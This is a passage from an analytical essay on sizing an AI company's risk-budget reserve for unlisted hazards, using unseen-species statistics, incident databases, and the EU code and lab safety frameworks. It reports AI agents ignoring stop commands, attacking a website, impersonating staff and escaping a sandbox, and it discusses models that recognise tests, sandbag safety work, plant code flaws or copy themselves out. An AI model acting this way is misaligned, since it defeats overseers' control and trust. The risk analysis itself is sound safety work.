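| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The study's figures suggest that experience helped somewhat, although only 29 mechanics took part. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

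Even the mechanics would have had to double their figure for "other" to get it right. They also had an easier task than a risk analyst, because they only had to remember familiar causes missing from a diagram, such as ignition failure. The experiment did not test whether people can estimate the risk from causes nobody has thought of, but it gives no reason to expect that they would do better at that.

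### The Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method that does not rely on intuition while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose that a database contains 60 incidents in 12 categories. Five of the categories have occurred once and two have occurred twice, and the other five account for the remaining 51 incidents. The Good–Turing estimate is

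Chance that the next incident is in a new category = categories seen once ÷ incidents = 5 ÷ 60 = 8%

This works because we can treat each of the 60 incidents in turn as the last to arrive. The last incident would have belonged to a new category only if none of the other 59 shared its category, which is true of five of the 60. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) still uses the formula and describes it as a reliable way to estimate unseen probabilities. With only five categories seen once, though, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

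The number of unseen categories requires a different formula. The usual one, Chao1, is named after the statistician Anne Chao, who published it in 1984:

Unseen categories = (categories seen once)² ÷ (2 × categories seen twice) = 25 ÷ 4 ≈ 6

The database would then have about 18 categories in all, a third of them unseen. When a search is nearly complete, even the rare categories should have turned up more than once. Finding many categories once and few twice suggests that more remain to be found. The estimate is best treated as a minimum, to be safe, because categories much rarer than those already found do not affect the counts.

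Both estimates are sensitive to how reviewers sort the incidents into categories. If a reviewer decides that two of the five one-off incidents were of the same kind, three categories have one incident and three have two. The estimated chance of a new category then falls from 8% to 5%, and the estimated number of unseen categories from 6 to 1.5.

Another formula predicts how many new categories a longer search would find. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Corbet asked how many new species another two years would bring. As *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts, Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later answered by alternately adding and subtracting the counts:

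118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − … = 75

For a trip of four years instead of two, the formula multiplies the first count by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8 and so on, which makes the multiplier for the fifteenth 32,768. A small error in one of the later counts can then dominate the answer. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the formula works well until the sample has doubled, but can become unstable after that.

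The butterfly estimate also assumed that Corbet would return to the same forests. A new AI model has different abilities from the last one and attracts different users, so predicting its incidents from the last model's is more like predicting the butterflies on one island from a catch on another. Even the Shuttle, whose unknown risk fell as flights accumulated, became more dangerous when NASA changed how it applied the foam.

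### Comparing independent searches

Ecologists also estimate animal populations by capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two teams that search separately for hazards:

Total hazards = number team A found × number team B found ÷ number both found

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's hazards, which suggests that its 15 are half of all the hazards, so the total would be 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so five would still be missing.

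Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several people look for faults in the same document or program, and managers use the overlap between their lists to help decide whether to inspect it again. Estimates of the number of faults tend to be too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the error to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. They proposed a correction based on past experience and found that it helped.

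The simple formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 20 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 20 hazards, and about 16 of them will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 24, when the true number is 40. Because the two teams have found nearly 24 between them, they would conclude that their list was almost complete, even though about 16 hazards were still missing. Two teams with the same training and checklist are especially likely to make this mistake.

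*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how much separate lists of AI hazards overlap. It collected 777 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into 23 subdomains, such as fraud, unfair discrimination and loss of human agency. The average document mentioned about a third of the subdomains, and even the most thorough missed seven. These figures probably exaggerate what a careful team would miss, because some documents were never meant to cover everything.

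Two of these documents picked at random would each mention almost eight subdomains and have about three in common. Capture–recapture would give an estimate of about 20 subdomains in total, fewer than the 23 already on the list.

### How fast the MIT list is growing

MIT's team has published four versions of the AI Risk Repository. *Repository Update* (2025) gives their dates and the approximate number of risks added each time.

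| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added | Risks per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 18 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 | 67 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 | 22 |

The number of risks per document shows no sign of falling. However, the team records each risk as its source presents it, so two documents that describe the same hazard in different words can add two entries. The versions also do not follow the order of discovery, since five of the nine documents added in December 2025 were from 2023 or 2024.

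The December 2024 update of the MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) still had 23 subdomains, and a year later there were 24. The Good–Turing estimate would have predicted about this much growth. In the first version, one subdomain, AI welfare and rights, appeared in only one document. The 43 documents mentioned subdomains roughly 320 times in all, so the chance that the next mention would be of a new one was about 0.3%. At that rate, the 31 documents added since should have produced about 0.7 new subdomains.

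One addition is too little evidence to confirm the method, and it may not have been a discovery. The new subdomain covers risks from several AI systems interacting. Anwar and colleagues had already discussed safety failures of this kind in a 2024 research agenda, so the team may just have decided that a known hazard deserved its own heading.

The existing subdomains are also broad enough to cover most surprises. If someone used an AI system to build a kind of weapon that no analyst had imagined, the team could file it under the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm without changing the list. A risk budget would divide its target among much narrower threat models. A company that had made an allocation for help with known pathogens would still need to set aside part of its target for the new weapon.

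### What incident records can support

The AI Incident Database numbers each case in which an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covered 101 new incidents (Atherton, 2025), and the one for May to July 2026 covered 148 (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1828.

Atherton divides the 148 incidents into ten groups, ranging in size from 27 cases (scams and impersonation) to five (economic and employment harms). Since no group has just one case, the Good–Turing estimate gives a zero chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. That estimate is worthless because Atherton drew up the groups to fit the incidents.

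A finer division gives a very different answer. One of the ten groups covers machines and safety systems in the physical world. Of its first 16 incidents, nine involve robotaxis and two involve delivery robots. The other five involve a humanoid robot, a surgical navigation system, an earthquake alert system, a driver-assistance system and an uncrewed naval vessel. These five types have each occurred only once, which gives a 5 in 16 (31%) chance that the next incident will involve a new type of machine. Chao1 puts the number of unseen types at 12 or 13. Because broad groups give lower estimates, a company and its critics could each choose the grouping that supports the reserve they want.

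Reports also arrive unevenly. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through local coverage for more. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. They also distort a Good–Turing estimate. In the example with 60 incidents, 15 more in one of the common categories would lower the estimated chance of a surprise from 8% to 7%, although nobody would have learned anything about rare hazards.

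Incident counts vary between databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers cases from news reports and lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. There is also no settled way to classify them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to test whether the models could classify incidents as consistently as people.

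None of these records supports an estimate that could be used to set a reserve. A company could collect better data by choosing its categories in advance, at the level of detail it uses for allocations, keeping them fixed, and logging every incident from the same group of systems. It would have to start a new count whenever it released a substantially different model. At the current pace of releases, that would leave little time for rare incidents to appear even once.

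### A count of incidents is not an amount of risk

Suppose that a company did have clean data and that they matched the invented example. The 8% would still be a share of incidents, whereas a reserve has to cover a share of the risk. Leaving aside whether anyone can give a probability to an unlisted hazard at all, the reserve depends on how harmful the unseen incidents are. If risk means expected harm, the reserve share is the unseen incidents' part of the total:

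| Average harm of an unseen incident compared with a known one | Reserve share |
|---|---|
| The same | 8% |
| 10 times as much | 48% |
| 100 times as much | 90% |

The incident record does not show which row applies. Small harms such as fake advertisements happen often enough to fill a database, but a once-in-a-century catastrophe will probably be missing from ten years of reports. It then adds nothing to the categories seen once or twice, so neither formula can detect it. A falling rate of surprises among small incidents is therefore a poor reason to release a reserve meant for large ones.

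### Near misses

Near misses could fill part of this gap, because they are more frequent than the disasters they resemble. The AI Incident Database already includes some. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, despite commands to stop. In late October, agents in safety tests run by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but an agent that ignores a stop command or attacks an outside website could do much more harm in other circumstances.

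If a company logged near misses systematically, it could turn a Good–Turing estimate into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose that it records 1,000 near misses in a year, and that 40 of them are the only one of their type. About 4% of near misses, or 40 a year, should then belong to types that nobody has recorded yet. If 1 near miss in 10,000 turns into a catastrophe, the unrecorded types contribute

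40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.004 catastrophes a year

That is one every 250 years. The company can compare this figure directly with its total risk target, which it could not do with a count of categories.

The 1 in 10,000 is the weak point of the estimate. A company might estimate it for a familiar type of failure by checking which safeguards worked and how often each one fails. For unrecorded types, it has to assume that the same safeguards would work equally well. If they failed ten times as often, the estimate would become one catastrophe every 25 years. The count of new types also depends on staff recognising and reporting near misses, so a company that improves its reporting will see more new types even if its systems have not become more dangerous.

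Near misses also do little to improve an estimate if analysts keep their old assumptions, as Boeing did after batteries failed during the 787's development. Analysts need to ask what would have happened with one fewer safeguard and revise the estimate accordingly.

Some AI hazards may give no warning of this kind. A new model may be the first that can help an attacker build a particular weapon, in which case earlier models would have produced no near misses to learn from. A model that behaved well until it had the chance to do serious damage would also produce no near misses.

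## Safety margins in current AI rules and company frameworks

Incident records can't yet show how much AI risk comes from unlisted hazards, but AI companies already have to decide how much room to leave for error. A European Union code requires them to leave a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once used a numerical buffer and gave it up after about a year.

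### The EU code's margin

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models, which EU law treats as posing "systemic risk". Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk it has identified, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The company writes its own criteria, usually as tiers of capability. For weapons, one tier might cover models that can explain how a known toxin works, and the next might cover models that can guide a novice through making it.

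When the signatory applies these criteria, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and allows for three problems:

1. The source of the risk may change, for example because the model gains capabilities after the assessment.
2. The assessment may be wrong. Testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
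3. Safeguards may fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

The code gives no size or formula for the margin. It also ties the margin to risks that the company has identified. An unidentified hazard has no criteria, so there is nothing to apply a margin to. A company could keep a reserve for unidentified hazards when it judges the overall risk, but the code does not require this.

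Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests but is off for 1% of exchanges, the share that gets through rises from 1% to about 2%, assuming dangerous requests are equally common in all exchanges. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to make such requests, so the real effect may have been small. But a safety margin based only on how well the filter works when it is on would not have accounted for the time it was off.

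The code requires signatories to consider past accuracy, which could lead to a larger margin. Errors found in hindsight, like those behind the Shuttle's ratio, can be far larger than analysts expected. An AI company could record how often it later found that a model belonged in a higher tier than it had thought, but the code doesn't include a method for turning past accuracy into a margin.

Signatories may also express risk in words, such as "moderate". If the limit is a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, a company can hold back half of it and require 1 in 2,000, but the smallest possible margin below "moderate" is one step down to "low", and nobody can tell how much risk that step represents.

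A signatory must explain its margins to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, in a report on each model. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. However, it has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see the margins.

### How signatories look for other risks

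Every signatory's list of risks includes four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also search for other risks, starting from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and using research, incident reports, near misses and information from the AI Office. The code's examples of other risks include major accidents, environmental damage and concentration of power.

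The company then analyses what could cause each risk, how quickly the harm could spread and whether it could be reversed. Its tests for these risks must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. It must review its whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

This is a more thorough search than the Clean Water Act requires for missing sources of phosphorus, and it should add some unlisted hazards to the list. But there is no allowance for hazards the search misses. The legal definition of systemic risk also narrows the search, because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It could exclude a danger that arises when millions of people use weaker models.

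### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic's policy included a buffer measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Tests were supposed to show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the next danger threshold, and the company planned to test again after every fourfold increase. If the threshold was at 600 units, a model trained with 100 could pass and the next test would be due at 400, which left a factor of 1.5 for errors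 in the tests. The whole buffer was about 2.6 doublings, with two for growth before the next test and only 0.6 for error.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative predictions later. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of what further training would do and an argument that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds.

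Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. It has no numerical risk target and no numerical buffer. It lists four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.
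- A model has enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- A model can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams.

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report that assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report must cover at least the policy's threat models and give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. A report can therefore cover a new threat model before the policy does. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy.

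A model's distance to a threshold can also change when the company revises the threshold, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July, and its threshold for new weapons in May. It says the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Better models make the distance harder to measure. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic says it is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The Pacific fisheries council enlarges its buffer when an assessment gets old. Anthropic has no formula for enlarging a margin when its tests stop working, although it has sometimes taken extra precautions. For example, after finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that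 a model had reached its automated research threshold, it began writing reports on the risk of sabotage by new models before its policy required them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. To be tracked, a hazard must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring hazards to be measurable could exclude those that are hard to quantify, just as the carbon budget left out abrupt permafrost thaw because models could not represent it well. The framework also has a separate list of hazards to research, including nuclear weapons and models that hide their abilities.

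OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version uses test scores to identify models that may have reached a threshold, which are then studied more closely. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Requiring a company to rule out a danger creates an implicit margin, because when the tests are poor, a model has to be further below the threshold before anyone can be confident that it hasn't crossed it.

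The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It sets no total probability of harm. The company uses alert thresholds, which are test results meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. In 2024 it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further tuning.

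Cyberattacks are on the EU's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists of risks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is for cyberattacks. Anthropic says its policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. A risk budget built from those four thresholds would leave out a known hazard. The company should give cyberattacks their own allocation rather than rely on a reserve to cover them.

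| Provision | What it makes room for | Size | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Capabilities gained after the assessment | Not given | Growth allowance |
| EU code | Wrong assessments and failed safeguards | Not given | Uncertainty margin |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Further training and test errors | 6 times the effective compute | Mostly growth allowance |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Weaknesses in the argument for safety | Not given | Implicit uncertainty margin |
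| OpenAI's caution over Astra | Capabilities the tests can't rule out | Depends on the evidence | Implicit uncertainty margin |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Progress before the next test | Not a fixed number | Growth allowance |

None of these is a reserve, because each margin belongs to a hazard that is already on the list.

### A category for other pathways

The nearest thing to a reserve is a line in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. For misalignment, it describes eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly do poor work on safety research, plant hidden flaws in code for later models to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company. The total is then

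Expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

The middle term is the counterpart of Kaplan and Garrick's category N+1. Anthropic rates it as low under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient" and defends that claim in about two pages, largely by citing how carefully its analysts looked for other pathways. A careful search is some evidence, but people who knew cars well still underestimated how much was missing from a fault tree.

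A verbal rating also cannot determine the size of a reserve. Suppose that "low" means anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that the risks from the eight pathways and from all others are both low. The ratio of unknown to known risk could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, and the reserve share could be from 9% to 91%. The term for all other pathways also covers only misalignment, so the sum would omit a catastrophe of a kind that fits none of Anthropic's threat models.

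An outside team could test the claim by capture–recapture if it listed pathways before reading Anthropic's list. Anthropic obtained a more limited review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. They work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

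### The argument over numbers

In their 2024 paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies state how much risk is too much. A company might promise that its model will not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU code, which allows but does not require numerical estimates of risk.

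Quantitative models have since made such estimates more practical. In the 2025 report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They broke each one into steps and asked experts, and language models simulating experts, how AI would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combined the answers. Adding up the results would give the risk from those nine kinds of attack but leave out any others. The example threshold in the 2024 paper has the same limitation, because it applies to one named route to harm.

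Anthropic avoids a numerical buffer mainly because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to determine how large it should be. It adds that specific methods soon become outdated, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models are too rigid. It also doesn't promise to keep its own risk below an absolute level, on the grounds that the danger to society depends on every developer, and if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

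That last point is a good reason to want a target for the whole industry. If five companies each kept their risk to 1 in 1,000, the total could still be about 5 in 1,000, just as doses from neighbouring nuclear sites can add up even when each site meets its own constraint. It is a weaker reason for a company to withhold an estimate of its own share, because that estimate would help a regulator add up the total.

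The tests are immature, which is a good reason not to use a precise figure such as six, but vague ratings have also been disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this rating and found significant problems with the rigour of its analysis. The evidence for a rough range would have the same weaknesses, but reviewers would at least know which probability it had to support.

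Ranges would also make changes easier to interpret. Constantin reported that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" between February and August. A reader cannot tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

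## How large an AI reserve would be, and whether it should grow with capability

Current AI rules and company frameworks don't specify how much of a risk target to reserve for unknown hazards, so a company that wanted a figure would have to borrow one from another field. The figures it could borrow range from zero to 90% of the target.

| Case | Reserve share | When people arrived at it | What it covers |
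|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 0% | In advance | Nothing |
| Carbon budget, 2021 | 2% | In advance | Known error |
| West Coast fish with good data | 6% | In advance | Known error |
| US water pollution limits | Usually 10% | In advance | Known error |
| Carbon budget, 2018 (optional) | 17% | In advance | Known omissions |
| Chemicals in drinking water, at EPA's 80% ceiling | 20% | In advance | Underestimated and unlisted sources |
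| US nuclear safety goals | 40% (prompt death), 80% (cancer) | In advance | Nothing in particular; the gap comes from rounding |
| Radiation, with one source at its cap | 70% | In advance | Mainly other regulated sources |
| Delta rocket | About 0% | Afterwards | Unlisted and underestimated hazards |
| Atlas rocket | 67% | Afterwards | Unlisted and underestimated hazards |
| New England groundfish | About 72% | Afterwards | Known error |
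| Reactors worldwide, to 2012 | 75% | Afterwards | Unlisted and underestimated hazards |
| Space Shuttle before flight 25 | 80% | Afterwards | Underestimated hazards |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 90% | Afterwards | Unlisted and underestimated hazards |

Outside the nuclear and radiation rows, the margins set in advance are all 20% or less. The shares worked out afterwards are all 67% or more, except Delta's. Part of this difference is a selection effect, since researchers mostly look back at things that went wrong. But the difference should still make a company wary of choosing 10% just because it is customary elsewhere.

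No row measures unlisted hazards alone, but the reactor record comes closest. Benjamin and colleagues point out that core melts from known risks have happened about once in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted 1 in 20,000, so the study was roughly right about the hazards it had counted. The other two accidents had causes that analysts had left out. That makes the unknown-to-known ratio 2 and the reserve share 67%. If Three Mile Island were classed as underestimated instead of unlisted, the ratio for unlisted hazards alone would fall to 0.5 and the share to 33%.

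### An AI budget with an invented target

Suppose a company wants its models to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. This target is only an example. The company lists the four threat models that the EU code requires companies to cover: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For simplicity, it gives them equal allocations.

| Unknown-to-known ratio | Reserve share | Four threat models together, per year | Each threat model, per year |
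|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 90 in a million | 22.5 in a million |
| 1 | 50% | 50 in a million | 12.5 in a million |
| 2 | 67% | 33 in a million | 8.3 in a million |
| 4 | 80% | 20 in a million | 5 in a million |
| 9 | 90% | 10 in a million | 2.5 in a million |

With a 10% reserve, the four threat models share a risk of 9 in 100,000. With an 80% reserve, they share 2 in 100,000, so each team has to get its risk 4.5 times lower. If every extra safeguard halves the risk, that takes two or three more safeguards for each threat model, provided the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

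The company could not confirm either allocation by watching its models. To be 95% sure that a threat model causes a catastrophe fewer than 5 times in a million years, it would need about 600,000 years without one, or about 130,000 years for the looser allocation. In both cases the teams would have to calculate the risk instead, and as with the Shuttle in 1982, an optimistic calculation can satisfy even a strict allocation.

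### Which row of NASA's table fits AI

The right row of NASA's table of suggested margins depends on a system's technology, time pressure, priorities and management.

AI clearly meets the technology condition. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that developers mostly don't design a model's abilities one by one. They train a predictor on a very large body of data, a "much simpler and less interpretable process", and then harness the resulting intelligence. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities soon and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". In NASA's table, scaling a design beyond what its makers understand also counts as new technology.

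Time pressure is also high. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last much more capable than anything the company has released. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Time pressure matters partly because hurried people make mistakes. In one method of estimating human error that Benjamin and colleagues cite, a constant shortage of time makes errors five times as likely.

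OpenAI and Anthropic have each put safety ahead of schedule at least once. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In late November, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by six weeks, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. But OpenAI also argues that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, which suggests that competition usually leads labs to put schedule ahead of safety.

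These conditions fit the row with a ratio of about 4, which gives a reserve of 80%. A company could argue for a ratio of 2 if it showed that safety consistently came first and that staff could challenge decisions. A critic could argue for a ratio of up to 9, on the grounds that the race is extreme and the technology is already well beyond its designers' experience. The allocation for each threat model would be 8.3 in a million at a ratio of 2, 5 at a ratio of 4, and 2.5 at a ratio of 9, so the choice of ratio changes it by a factor of about three.

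NASA's table may not apply to AI. It requires comparable systems with long records, and Benjamin and colleagues say that its ratios also don't apply to an analysis that knowingly leaves out important sources of risk. AI assessments don't yet meet this standard. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) found that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and frequently make no serious attempt to assess the range of ways AI could cause harm. Suppose the company in the example counts a risk of 20 in a million, but a full assessment would have found 60. If unknown hazards add four times that 60, the total risk is 300 in a million, three times the target, even though the company kept an 80% reserve.

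Another difference from rockets is that someone who wants to misuse an AI model will try other routes when the listed ones are blocked. Tighter controls on listed hazards could then increase the unlisted risk, whereas Benjamin and colleagues expect listed and unlisted risk to fall together. On the other hand, an AI company can often change or withdraw a model within hours of noticing a problem, while the Shuttle's crew had to finish the flight. That might justify a smaller ratio for hazards that develop slowly enough for someone to notice.

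### A reserve that resets with each new model

More capable models may be more dangerous without requiring a larger reserve share. If a new model doubles both the listed and the unlisted risk, the unlisted risk is still 4 times the listed risk, and the share stays at 80%. The company would have to halve the listed risk again to get back within its target, but it would not have to change the budget. The share should rise only if the unlisted risk grows faster than the listed risk.

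When capability jumps, the new model may be able to cause harm in ways that analysts have never had reason to consider, whereas they have had time to find and list the old model's hazards. Experience with the old model also becomes less informative. If that model could not have carried out a complicated attack, experience with it is no evidence of how often a more capable model would.

The Shuttle and rocket records suggest a simple way to model this. Start each new model with a ratio of 4 and let it decline with use at the rate that Benjamin and colleagues found:

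Ratio after n trials = 4 × e^(−0.018n)

The ratio falls from 4 to 1 after about 77 trials (ln 4 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 77), and the reserve share falls from 80% to 50%. When the company introduces a substantially more capable model, n resets to zero. The figure of 77 is rough because Benjamin and colleagues fitted the rate to the total risk and used it to approximate the rate for the unknown part. If the total risk falls at this rate while the known risk stays the same, the ratio reaches 1 after only 51 trials.

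For a rocket, a trial is a launch, but AI has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of what to count as a trial matters a great deal. The table assumes a substantially new model every 60 days, roughly the pace of Anthropic's three internal models.

| What counts as one trial | Time for the ratio to fall to 1 | Ratio just before the next reset | Reserve share then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day of use | 77 days | 1.4 | 58% |
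| A week of use | 18 months | 3.4 | 77% |
| A month of use | More than 6 years | 3.9 | 79% |

If each week or month of use counts as one trial, the reserve hardly falls before the next model arrives. Counting each day as a trial seems generous, because a day of ordinary conversations reveals very little about the risk of rare catastrophes. For the reserve to fall, experience also has to expose problems that the company then fixes, which mostly did not happen during the Shuttle's early flights.

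A full reset may be too strict for a minor update, which is more like the Delta rocket's improvement on a familiar design. A company could use a partial reset:

New ratio = old ratio + s × (4 − old ratio)

Here s is the size of the jump, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a model that makes past experience worthless). If the ratio has fallen to 1, a jump of 0.5 raises it back to 2.5, which requires a reserve of 71%.

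### Models that recognise tests

Some hazards have grown with capability. For example, a model may recognise when developers are testing it, and could then behave well in the test and differently in use. A less capable model could not do this deliberately because it could not tell test from use. Davidmanheim quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of being tested or trained, and the main methods of checking their alignment to get worse. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox is another example, since an agent must be fairly capable to get out.

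Test awareness undermines a risk budget more than an ordinary new hazard would, because it makes the estimates for all four threat models less reliable at once. Similarly, a marine heatwave can make every assessment of a fish stock wrong in the same direction. If good test results led the company to estimate 5 in a million for each threat model when the true figure was 15, the listed hazards would take up 60 in a million, leaving 40% of the target for everything else.

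This supports resetting the reserve but doesn't show by how much. Nobody has compared the number of unlisted hazards before each jump with the number already listed. Developers also foresaw some of the new risks. They had put the agent in a sandbox because they thought it might do something unwanted.

### Problems with a growing reserve

To reset a reserve, a company has to know when capability has jumped. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models use in AI research were also getting harder to measure. Access to a company's internal evidence doesn't settle whether a jump has happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations,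 and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. If the size of the reserve depended on such evidence, outsiders could seldom check whether it was right, and the company would have a reason to describe each jump as small.

More capable models can also help find hazards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that AI is already strengthening defences against cyber threats. Suppose the listed risk is 1 unit and the unlisted risk is 4, and a new model finds half of the unlisted risk. If the company only adds those hazards to the list, the listed risk becomes 3 and the unlisted risk 2, so the reserve share falls from 80% to 40% while the total risk stays at 5. If the company also fixes them, the total falls to 3 and the reserve share is 67%. But the new model will also bring new hazards, and it may be a poor judge of those that involve its own behaviour.

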